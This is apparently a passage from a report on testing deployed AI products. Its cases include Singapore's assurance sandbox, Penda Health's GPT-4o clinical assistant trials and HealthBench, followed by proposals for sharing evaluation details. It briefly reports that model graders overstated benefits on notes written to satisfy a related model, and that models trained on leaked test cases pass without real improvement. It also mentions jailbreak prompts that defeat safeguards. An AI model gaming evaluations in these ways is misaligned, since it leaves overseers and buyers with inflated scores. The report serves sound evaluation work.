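The pilot continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025 and was still running in May 2026 (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 13 cases for 2026, including a legal search tool and a chatbot that gives doctors clinical guidance. Three pilot participants returned with new projects: Changi General Hospital, the technology company NCS and the customer-service chatbot maker Fourtitude. Their return suggests they found the testing worthwhile, but it does not show that their products became safer.

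In one of the 2026 cases, AIDX tested a feature on JobStreet, SEEK's recruitment site, that shows candidates how well they fit a job and how to stand out. The AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* describes how AIDX used a language model to invent candidates and had people check a sample of them. SEEK paired the candidates with real job advertisements from April 2026, ran the pairs through a secure copy of its system and sent AIDX the answers.

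For the bias test, AIDX changed details such as a candidate's race, gender or university while keeping the qualifications the same. It also made ten reworded versions of each profile, because a model may respond differently to rewording alone. If rewording changes the advice as much as changing the candidate's race does, a difference in advice between races is weak evidence of racial bias. AIDX used about 5,000 profiles but did not cover age, religion, nationality, marital status or disability.

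A language model scored most of the results, and people reviewed some of its judgements. AIDX reports that strict safeguards could make the advice less useful, but it gives no scores and describes no change that SEEK made. The test took 40 working days of AIDX's time and four of SEEK's. An outside specialist can therefore do most of the work, although AIDX found that it can test less deeply and automate less when it has limited access to a system.

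AIDX also warns that, in many applications, a crash or time-out can look like a deliberate refusal. Suppose a product receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 80, answers 10 and crashes on 10. If the tester counts every request without a harmful answer as a success, the product scores 90%, even though it refused only 80. Fixing the crashes could then lower its safety score, because the product might answer some of the requests that used to crash it.

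## How OpenAI and a clinic group in Kenya tested a medical assistant

AI Consult is a medical assistant that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Penda Health, a group of 16 affordable clinics in Nairobi, built it on GPT-4o. OpenAI worked directly with Penda to study the product, whereas no leading model developer helped design the tests in Singapore's pilot. OpenAI paid for the first study, in 2025, and helped analyse it. A randomised trial with other funders began that April, and its results appeared in 2026.

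### From a button to a background check

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then treat almost any condition. In February 2024, Penda gave the officers the first version of AI Consult. A clinician who wanted a second opinion clicked a button in the patient's electronic record, chose a topic and read the model's comments.

Penda's quality team scored 100 of these responses from real visits on a scale of 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that none was rated harmful. Sixty-four scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, while one visit had too few notes to assess. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct, useful advice.

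The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. When the clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read. A red alert pops up, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing. The clinician can still keep the original decision.

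Penda set the thresholds for these colours by writing definitions and examples into the prompt. Missing vital signs always produced a red alert. Early prompts also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, but acting on all of them would have changed clinicians' note-taking too much, so Penda relaxed that threshold. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that Penda also had to stop alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, which its clinics do not routinely take. OpenAI could not have chosen these thresholds alone, because they depend on how Penda's clinics work.

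Timing also mattered. Penda considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. After launch, staff who watched clinicians at work found that many simultaneous requests were delaying the advice, and engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Penda had chosen GPT-4o partly because it valued speed over the better answers of slower reasoning models.

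Even so, the tool changed little in its first month. The software also ran silently for clinicians without access and recorded the alerts they would have seen, so Penda could compare the two groups. Both finished 35–40% of visits with a red alert unresolved. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues and showed each clinician how their rate compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among those without it.

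A test of the model's answers would have missed most of these problems, as Penda's audit of the first version did. The study can't show which fix mattered most, because Penda improved the software and coached its staff within a few weeks of each other, while clinicians were also gaining experience. Nobody compared the two versions side by side.

### What independent physicians found

Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. After some departures, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025, and the main results come from March onwards. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its figures for the two groups, 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's own account gives 20,859 for the first group, which fits the total, so the paper's 20,589 probably has two digits swapped.

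OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to review a random sample of 5,666 visits. They read the notes without knowing about the tool or the purpose of the study. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. Korom and colleagues then calculated

relative reduction = 1 − (error rate with the tool / error rate without it)

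| Type of error | Relative reduction | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

By these figures, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Raters still found many errors. Adjusting for differences between clinics, patients and clinicians barely changed these results. In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were only 6.4% for diagnostic errors and 4.3% for treatment errors, and both intervals included zero.

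The raters often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement usually hides a difference between groups rather than creating one. It is a more serious problem that the raters saw only the notes from each visit. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the "errors" the tool prevented may have been good care that clinicians would otherwise have failed to write down. Longer notes could explain much of the improvement in histories, but they are a weaker explanation for the fall in inappropriate medicines, which the raters also found.

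The alert colours gave some indication of treatment errors but were far from reliable. Raters found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits whose final treatment alert was red and in 33.6% of those that ended on green. The colours did not indicate testing errors, which raters found in 29.4% of red visits and 30.7% of green ones. Consultations were also longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

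### Whether patients did better

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients had an answer on record. Whether patients went elsewhere for help was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%, compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got what they wanted.

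Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, including one about a death in each group. The software had produced red alerts in both of these cases. One clinician did not have access to them, and the other may not have seen them because alerts were not yet reliably visible. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial whose main measure was patients' health. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged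 each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of other patients, so the simple odds ratio is

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

which is slightly worse for the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the ratio was 0.77, slightly better for the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Adjustment made sense because the groups were unevenly spread. At one clinic, 329 of the 353 patients were in the AI group. But a result that changes direction this way is weak support for a benefit, and the interval includes no effect.

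The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. If the true odds ratio is 0.77, failures would fall only to about 1.5%. A trial would need roughly 40,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that smaller drop, using this trial's own allowance for similarities among each clinician's patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's probable heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. A trial of this size could easily miss a benefit that rare, and could also miss rare harms.

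The trial does support the earlier finding about clinicians' decisions. Experts who reviewed 2,000 records were more likely to judge the diagnosis appropriate when the clinician had the tool (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the result for treatment plans was similar. Like the raters in 2025, they based their judgments on notes. The trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use for fever or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition, although some of these comparisons involved few patients.

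Records improved but outcomes did not change, perhaps partly because clinicians often did not fully follow the tool's advice. Reviewers of 1,000 red alerts judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it measured what happens in ordinary practice. It began in the same clinics four days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably already used the tool and learned from it, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

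### HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published

Running a study in working clinics takes months, so developers also need a test they can repeat on every new model. In 2025, OpenAI released one called HealthBench, with 5,000 health conversations. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of things a good answer should or should not do, with points for each. The 262 physicians who took part had practised in 60 countries. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and that models generated most of the conversations.

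Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version for the UK government's open testing software, illustrates the scoring with the example of a woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar.

| Criterion | Points if the answer meets it |
|---|---|
| Explains why patients need insulin | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor safely | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
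| Recommends asking a clinician about the dose | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 |

A second model, the grader, decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is

points earned / total of the positive points

An answer that meets the first four criteria and avoids the last two scores 22/22, or 100%. If it also invents a clinical fact, it scores (22 − 8)/22, or 64%. A truthful answer that omits the needles and the advice about dosage scores only 12/22, or 55%, though a clinic might well prefer it to the one with the invented fact. *ClinConsensus* instead requires an answer to cover a minimum share of the rubric, which makes it harder for strengths to make up for serious gaps.

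OpenAI published the conversations, rubrics and code, so a clinic can run the same test on any model or write rubrics in the same format for its own cases. It also released a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, another set limited to 34 behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed, and more than 60,000 physician-checked judgements for testing a grader. European law requires developers to give their customers far less of the evaluation design than this.

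Physicians working without AI scored 13% on HealthBench, compared with 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for OpenAI's later model o3. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness, which favours long answers, and a busy doctor may write only what the patient needs next. The physicians' low score therefore does not show that they gave dangerous advice.

HealthBench scores are also a poor predictor of whether a tool will work in a clinic. GPT-4o scored 32%, but it reduced rated errors at Penda once clinicians acted on its advice. A model with twice the score would not have fixed the slow software or the badly timed alerts, and a slower model could have made the delay worse. Average scores also hide failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 survey, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench drops by a third and that models remain unreliable at recognising emergencies and asking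 for missing information.

### When a model grades the answers

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader and found that it agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another. This is a modest standard, since *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that both kinds of agreement were between 55% and 75%, and that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

The choice of grader can also change scores substantially. Inspect Evals used GPT-4o mini as the grader on 250 conversations and gave o3 50.5% instead of 60%. On the difficult set, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5% instead of 2%. Differences in the sample may explain some of these changes, so a buyer should compare scores only if they come from the same grader and questions.

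The results in *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, are more encouraging. Graders from three companies scored Claude Opus 4.7's answers to 200 cases, and their average scores differed by less than 3%. They agreed with a panel of physicians about as well as with each other. None of the graders came from Anthropic, Claude's developer, so the experiment could not test for the bias that Kim and colleagues found in their study of shared errors, where graders favoured their own company's models.

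The main results at Penda came from physicians' ratings of patient visits, but the researchers also had GPT-4.1 and o3 rate the visits. The models' ratings agreed with the physicians' slightly more than the physicians' ratings agreed with each other, but they showed larger reductions in treatment errors (21.5% and 19.1%, compared with 12.7% from the physicians' ratings). Korom and colleagues suggest that this happened because clinicians had been revising their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model, and other OpenAI models then graded those notes. The researchers could tell that the models' estimates were higher only because physicians had rated the same visits.

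### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's successor test covers work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three physicians reviewed each rubric (*HealthBench Professional*). According to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership), about a third of the examples come from physicians' attempts to expose weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. The scores therefore do not estimate how well a model handles an ordinary day's questions.

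The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the launch results:

| Source of answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher inside a product designed for clinicians than it did alone, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.4 alone and its two closest rivals here. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, 60.5, on LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*, a third-party list of three models. That score is adjusted for answer length, so it may not be directly comparable with the launch results.

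OpenAI's selection of the examples could bias these comparisons in either direction. It chose conversations that its own models handled poorly, which should put those models at a disadvantage. But the conversations took place in OpenAI's product, so the test may favour the kinds of answer that the product was built to give.

### OpenAI's part in judging its own model

OpenAI and Penda both stood to gain from a successful result in the 2025 study. OpenAI funded the study, advised on the tool, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten worked at Penda. Random assignment, and raters who did not know which group each visit belonged to, made it hard for either organisation to bias the error counts. The researchers published their analysis code and reported that patients' outcomes had not clearly improved. Privacy rules kept the patient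 records confidential, however, so outsiders could not rate the visits again.

These safeguards do less to protect the choice of what to measure. OpenAI's announcement led with a drop in clinical errors, while the trial led with treatment failures, where it found no significant change. Both measures are reasonable, but they would give a clinic deciding whether to buy the tool very different impressions.

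The trial was more independent. The Gates Foundation paid for it and PATH, a global health organisation, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication. Penda still had such a role, since three authors worked there. Two of those three also held options on its stock.

Neither study shows how the tool would perform outside Penda, where its effect could be larger or smaller. Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and automated guideline reminders since 2019, which made AI Consult easier to introduce. The group also audited its clinicians regularly, so there may have been less room for improvement than in a clinic with weaker supervision.

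Another clinic group will need a different model because OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues have published the full prompt. They also plan to release the notes, alerts and expert scores for the 2,000 reviewed cases within a year of publication, with patients' identities removed. The new group could test its chosen model on those notes before using it with patients, then set its own thresholds and monitor whether its clinicians act on the alerts.

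## Proposals for what developers and deployers should share about tests

OpenAI and Penda could design their tests together because they worked on the same product for months. Most firms that build on a general-purpose model see only the scores that its developer publishes, and European law entitles them to little more. Researchers, governments and companies have proposed several ways to share the missing details of these tests.

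### How the choice of cases changes a score

As an invented example, suppose a developer tests how well its model answers questions about contracts. Easy questions make up 90% of the test, and the model fails 1% of them. Hard questions make up the other 10%, and it fails 11% of those. The developer reports an overall failure rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%

A law firm that buys the model gets few easy questions, because its clients answer those themselves. Its mix is 30% easy and 70% hard, so it should expect a failure rate of

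0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 11% = 8%

The developer's figure is correct, but the firm will see four times as many failures. The firm could also choose the wrong model if it relies on the published score. A rival that fails 3% of both easy and hard questions would look worse in the developer's test (3% compared with 2%) but do much better at the firm (3% compared with 8%).

If the developer published a failure rate for each type of question, the firm could do this calculation itself. It would also need to know how many questions of each type the test contained. In a test of 1,000 questions, only 100 would be hard, and 11 failures out of 100 are consistent with a true failure rate of about 6% to 19%, so the firm's overall failure rate could be about 5% to 13%. Finally, the firm would need to see some of the questions, because the developer may count a contract as hard when it is long, while the firm's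 hard contracts are short but badly drafted.

### What the proposals would tell a deployer

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute lists what anyone who evaluates a model should disclose. It says evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the kind of use it represents, the cases and scoring method, the exact version and settings of the model, and any conflicts of interest. If a language model scored the answers, they should also give its version and prompt, and explain how far people checked its judgements.

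They should also report a margin of error. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better. The law firm would learn most of what it needs to know from such a report, although the list does not explicitly include separate results for each type of case.

The post belongs to a series by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that work on AI testing. The network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union and Kenya, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). But the Canadian list is only advice, and the institute names no organisation that follows it.

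*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that gathers published test results into one format and traces each score to the exact test behind it. For instance, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on a mathematics benchmark called MATH is its accuracy on the advanced part of one version, MATH-500. This proposal comes closest to solving the law firm's problem, because a deployer that can see the score for each part of a benchmark can weight the parts to match its own work.

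The site covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, it lacks at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Developers' reports were the least complete. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

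Missing settings matter because testers often get different results on the same measure. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had used the same measure. In 94 of these groups, the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the threshold is not adjusted for sample size.

They also report that the typical benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation they look for. This figure is low partly because their site takes its benchmark descriptions from another project and had matched descriptions for only 211 of 635 benchmarks.

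*A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, by the EvalEval Coalition researchers behind the site, asks developers to upload their results and settings themselves. Thirty organisations have contributed results, but the site also copies scores from public leaderboards, so a developer's results can appear there even if the developer did not submit them. If a developer does not publish a figure, the site leaves the space blank instead of estimating it. Work to connect the site to Hugging Face is under way.

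Deployers and outside researchers should also report faults to developers, because they find some that developers missed. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* proposes a standard report that identifies the system, describes the fault and how to reproduce it, and lists any policies it violates. For faulty answers, the report should also estimate how often they occur. A central office would send the report to every affected company, since similar systems often share a fault, and publish it after a delay. Singapore's pilot had no such channel. If SoftServe had traced the errors in the colonoscopy tool to Claude, this office could have alerted both Anthropic and other hospitals.

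The full proposal has 34 authors with ties to 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Staff who sign a proposal do not commit their employers to it, though, and Longpre and Appel name no company that has adopted the report. Some developers already pay outsiders who find faults, but many pay only for security faults, which would not include an invented sentence in a medical note.

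A deployer also needs to know which earlier models its product depends on. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues, 2024) proposes a machine-readable record for each model, listing the models and datasets that went into it along with test results. When someone finds a fault in a model, software could use these records to automatically warn everyone who built on it, much as programmers already receive warnings about faulty software packages.

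Wang and colleagues illustrate the need with PLIP, a model that links images of diseased tissue to text. Its developers took 32,000 training images from LAION-5B, a huge public dataset in which Stanford researchers later found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse. PLIP's share probably contained none of them, because LAION-5B has more than five billion images, but a hospital that used a model built on PLIP would still want to know. Finding four medical models that relied on PLIP took Wang and colleagues over 60 hours of reading papers and documentation. In 2024, they had published just over 50 records and hoped that the model-sharing platforms Hugging Face and Kaggle would generate more automatically.

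In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, written for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya ask companies to share how people use their models after release, what incidents occur and what feedback users give. They also ask companies to support research on wider effects, such as changes in employment. Raman and colleagues want developers to disclose how their models are used so that investigators can trace discrimination, but the same information would improve tests. For example, a developer that knew most of its customers' questions about contracts were hard would have little excuse for using a test in which 90% were easy.

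Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers collect some of this information but generally do not share it. They single out Anthropic's reports on how people use Claude as an early example to build on. One difficulty is that no one company has all the information. The developer may not see how a product performs, and privacy rules or worries about competitors may prevent the firm that sells the product from sharing what it sees.

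| Proposal | Who provides the information | Who receives it | What a deployer could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian list | Anyone who runs a test | The public, with sensitive details only for trusted bodies or the developer | What the test measured, on which version, and the margin of error |
| Evaluation Cards | Developers, outside testers and public leaderboards | Anyone | Scores for each part of a benchmark, and which settings are missing |
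| Flaw reports | Researchers and users | Affected companies, then the public | How to reproduce a fault and how often it occurs |
| Model records | Developers and volunteers | Anyone who builds on the model | Which earlier models and data it depends on |
| Reports after release | Developers and deployers | The public and trusted researchers | How people really use the model, and what goes wrong |

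A deployer could use all five and still have no way to tell the developer, before a test, which errors its own users could not tolerate.

### How other fields decide where to test

From December 2024, Microsoft consulted experts in fields that have tested risky products for much longer than the AI industry: civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Its *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports that aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals rely on strict tests before use, which give strong assurance but are expensive and slow to change. Cybersecurity and bank stress testing are more flexible, and often use tests to learn about a changing risk rather than to approve or reject a product.

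Genome editing and nanotechnology resemble general-purpose AI most closely, because each is one technology with many uses. Experts in both fields found it hard to decide in the abstract how much risk was acceptable, but could assess the risk much better once they knew the application. On Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, policy director Amanda Craig Deckard explains that nanoparticles reach people in different ways in chemicals, electronics, medicines and construction. People are exposed far less to a particle sealed inside a phone, for example, than to the same particle in a pill. Both fields still test the technology itself but put more emphasis on testing it in the context of use.

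The comparison supports system-level testing, but model-level testing is still just as necessary. OpenAI could see before release that Whisper invented sentences, without knowing which clinics would use the model. Microsoft sells models and products, and would benefit from rules that leave more of the testing to its customers. However, Craig Deckard says that both levels are essential, and that good practice is less developed for whole systems than for models.

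The experts agreed that early choices about how to regulate and test a technology are hard to reverse. Pharmaceutical regulation, for example, developed around tests before sale. Regulators sometimes require further studies afterwards, but companies do not always carry them out, partly because regulators have limited resources for enforcement. The software industry faced fewer tests before sale and developed customs for reporting and fixing faults later. An AI law that concentrates on tests before release could, like pharmaceutical regulation, leave little money or attention for what deployers discover.

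None of the eight fields gave Microsoft a ready-made list of what developers and deployers should tell each other. Craig Deckard said she wanted to study this question further.

### How a developer and a deployer could test a product together

The sketch below combines the proposals into a single procedure, using the Kyiv firm and its legal assistant as an example. The procedure has no track record.

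The firm starts by telling the developer what the assistant is for and which errors it cannot accept. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, argue that the use determines which risks matter. A false statement in the summary of a film review does little harm, but one in the summary of a contract could be costly. The Kyiv firm might accept clumsy wording but refuse to sell an assistant that relies on repealed law in more than one answer in 200. The firm also tells the developer what mix of easy and hard questions it expects. If it worries about revealing its plans, it can describe types of question without sharing any client's words, and ask the developer to sign a confidentiality agreement.

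Both sides then write test cases. The firm's lawyers know which mistakes would lose a case in a Ukrainian court, and the developer knows where its model tends to perform poorly, perhaps on very long documents or text that mixes two languages. The two sides agree on the scoring rules and pass mark before anyone sees a result, so that neither can adjust them to suit the outcome. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends a similar precaution for outside evaluators, who would record before testing what information they need and justify any later changes.

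The assistant would have to answer 598 random questions without once relying on repealed law before the firm could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below the limit of one in 200. The calculation is the same one used for Nabla's 187 clips. The firm cannot test that many cases for every possible error, which is a good reason to keep the list of intolerable errors short.

Next, the developer supplies the model's settings, its known faults and any test code that the firm can reuse. It should also guarantee that the model version will not change during the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that some developers updated a model halfway through an outside evaluator's test, which invalidated the earlier results. It also reports that some providers switched to a weaker version when their servers were busy, without telling anyone.

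None of this reveals how the developer trained the model, so legal risk is a better reason to refuse than trade secrets. A written list of known faults could help someone who later sues the developer, and Pratt and Tanjaya mention possible legal scrutiny among the reasons companies keep such information private. The list also creates a risk for the deployer, who would find it harder to claim ignorance of a listed fault. Both may therefore prefer not to put known faults in writing. A contract that requires the developer to disclose them would change this, because staying silent would then carry legal risk too.

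Sharing prompts that defeat the model's safeguards requires more care. The Canadian institute suggests different versions of a report for different readers. The public would learn roughly how the evaluators tested the model, trusted bodies such as governments would see more under suitable controls, and the developer would get the details it needs to fix the problem. The Kyiv firm could probably manage with the failure rate and a general description.

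Before the developer sees the cases, the firm divides them at random and keeps half secret. Otherwise the developer might train a later model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model could pass without improving at anything else. Publishing cases has benefits, as Nabla's reuse of the Whisper clips showed, but new models may have trained on published cases such as the conversations in HealthBench. ISED warns that keeping back a few cases is not enough, because a developer can use the published ones to generate many similar examples for training.

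The secret half also shows whether training on the shared cases has inflated the score. Suppose a new version gets 96% of 200 shared cases right but only 88% of 200 secret ones. The standard error of the difference is

√( 0.96 × 0.04 / 200 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 200 ) = 2.7 percentage points

The gap of 8 points is about three times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain it. This inference holds only if the firm divided the cases at random. If it had kept the hardest ones for itself, the secret score would be lower anyway.

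A firm that uses an API sends every question to the developer's computers, which makes it hard to keep test cases secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most work on access has protected developers' secrets and neglected those of evaluators. The Kyiv firm could download an open-weight model and run the secret cases on its own machines. With an API, the simplest protection is a contract that forbids the developer to keep or train on the test questions, though the firm would have to trust the developer to obey it.

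After the test, the firm sends the developer its failure rates for each type of question, with examples from the shared half. The firm should also send what the search function retrieved and what instructions the model received. Without these, the developer cannot tell whether the model failed to use the right statute or never received it. If the fault lies in the model, the developer should tell its other customers, such as tax advisers, because they may have the same problem.

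The firm repeats the process after any update to the model, the instructions or the database of statutes, using the existing cases as a regression test. Each time the firm changes its product to fix a failure on a secret case, that case becomes a worse measure of how the product handles unfamiliar questions. The firm should therefore replace some of the secret cases in every round. New questions from clients are a good source.

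### Firms that are too small to run their own tests

Craig Deckard argues that small businesses need standard tests they can pick up and use, because they cannot put the same resources into testing as large companies. In Singapore's pilot, PwC wrote 600 test cases and spent hundreds of hours on testing, which two lawyers running a small practice cannot do.

Small firms could also pool their test cases. Passing 50 cases without a failure would only rule out a failure rate above 5.8%. If 12 firms each wrote 50 cases and shared them, each firm could run all 600 on its own product, and passing them all would rule out a failure rate above 0.5%. Resaro found that the same model could pass in one product and fail in another, so each firm would still need to run the tests itself. The firms would also have to do similar work, or the mix of pooled cases would be wrong for some firms.

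The Canadian institute thinks that impartial third parties, including the members of its own network, are well suited to looking after the secret half of the pool. For lawyers, a bar association might be more practical, since it would know when a change in the law had made a correct answer wrong.

### Access for outside evaluators

A firm that cannot test a model itself may depend on an outside evaluator, but developers decide who can examine a model and how closely. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews evidence that access and legal protection are unevenly distributed, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from the US government agency NTIA, also lists researchers' liability among the main risks. Longpre and Appel propose a safe harbour, in which a company promises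 not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke its published rules.

Evaluators can also do better work when they see more than the model's answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to different words. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's full internal workings and fine-tune it. An evaluator also needs enough time and information about how the developer built and tested the model. Two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

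For developers, the main drawbacks of giving evaluators more access are the risk of leaks or misuse and the staff time required. Word probabilities can help a competitor work out a model's size. An evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, and one that receives a version without safeguards could misuse it. Charnock and colleagues recommend protections that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, permissions limited to the task and a staff member to coordinate the work. These protections also take up staff time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that background checks and escorts for visiting evaluators make a review slower and more expensive.

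Charnock and colleagues think the benefits may outweigh these costs, partly because companies often undergo outside tests that no law requires. This shows that those companies find the present, limited arrangements worthwhile, but it is weak evidence for wider access because they choose how much to reveal. Technology could lower the costs. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes special hardware that would let evaluators study a model's internal signals without seeing its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes, however, that developers have not adopted all the secure methods that are already possible.

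The worst of these drawbacks do not apply to most specialised products. Charnock and colleagues are concerned with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, in which an evaluator may need to remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do. Someone who tests the Kyiv assistant needs a fixed version, its settings and a list of known faults, but not the weights. A developer can reasonably refuse to let a small consultancy fine-tune its most advanced model and still give the consultancy everything it needs to test a product.

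According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law will require companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. These audits will check whether the developer complies with the law, so deployers may learn little from them about how a model performs in their own products.

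Developers and evaluators will sometimes disagree about what information a test requires. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that an arbitrator decide whether the developer must hand over the information or may offer an alternative. The evaluator's report would separate what passed, what failed and what nobody could assess because information was missing. If evaluators left out the last category, a developer could improve its results by withholding information that would have exposed a failure.
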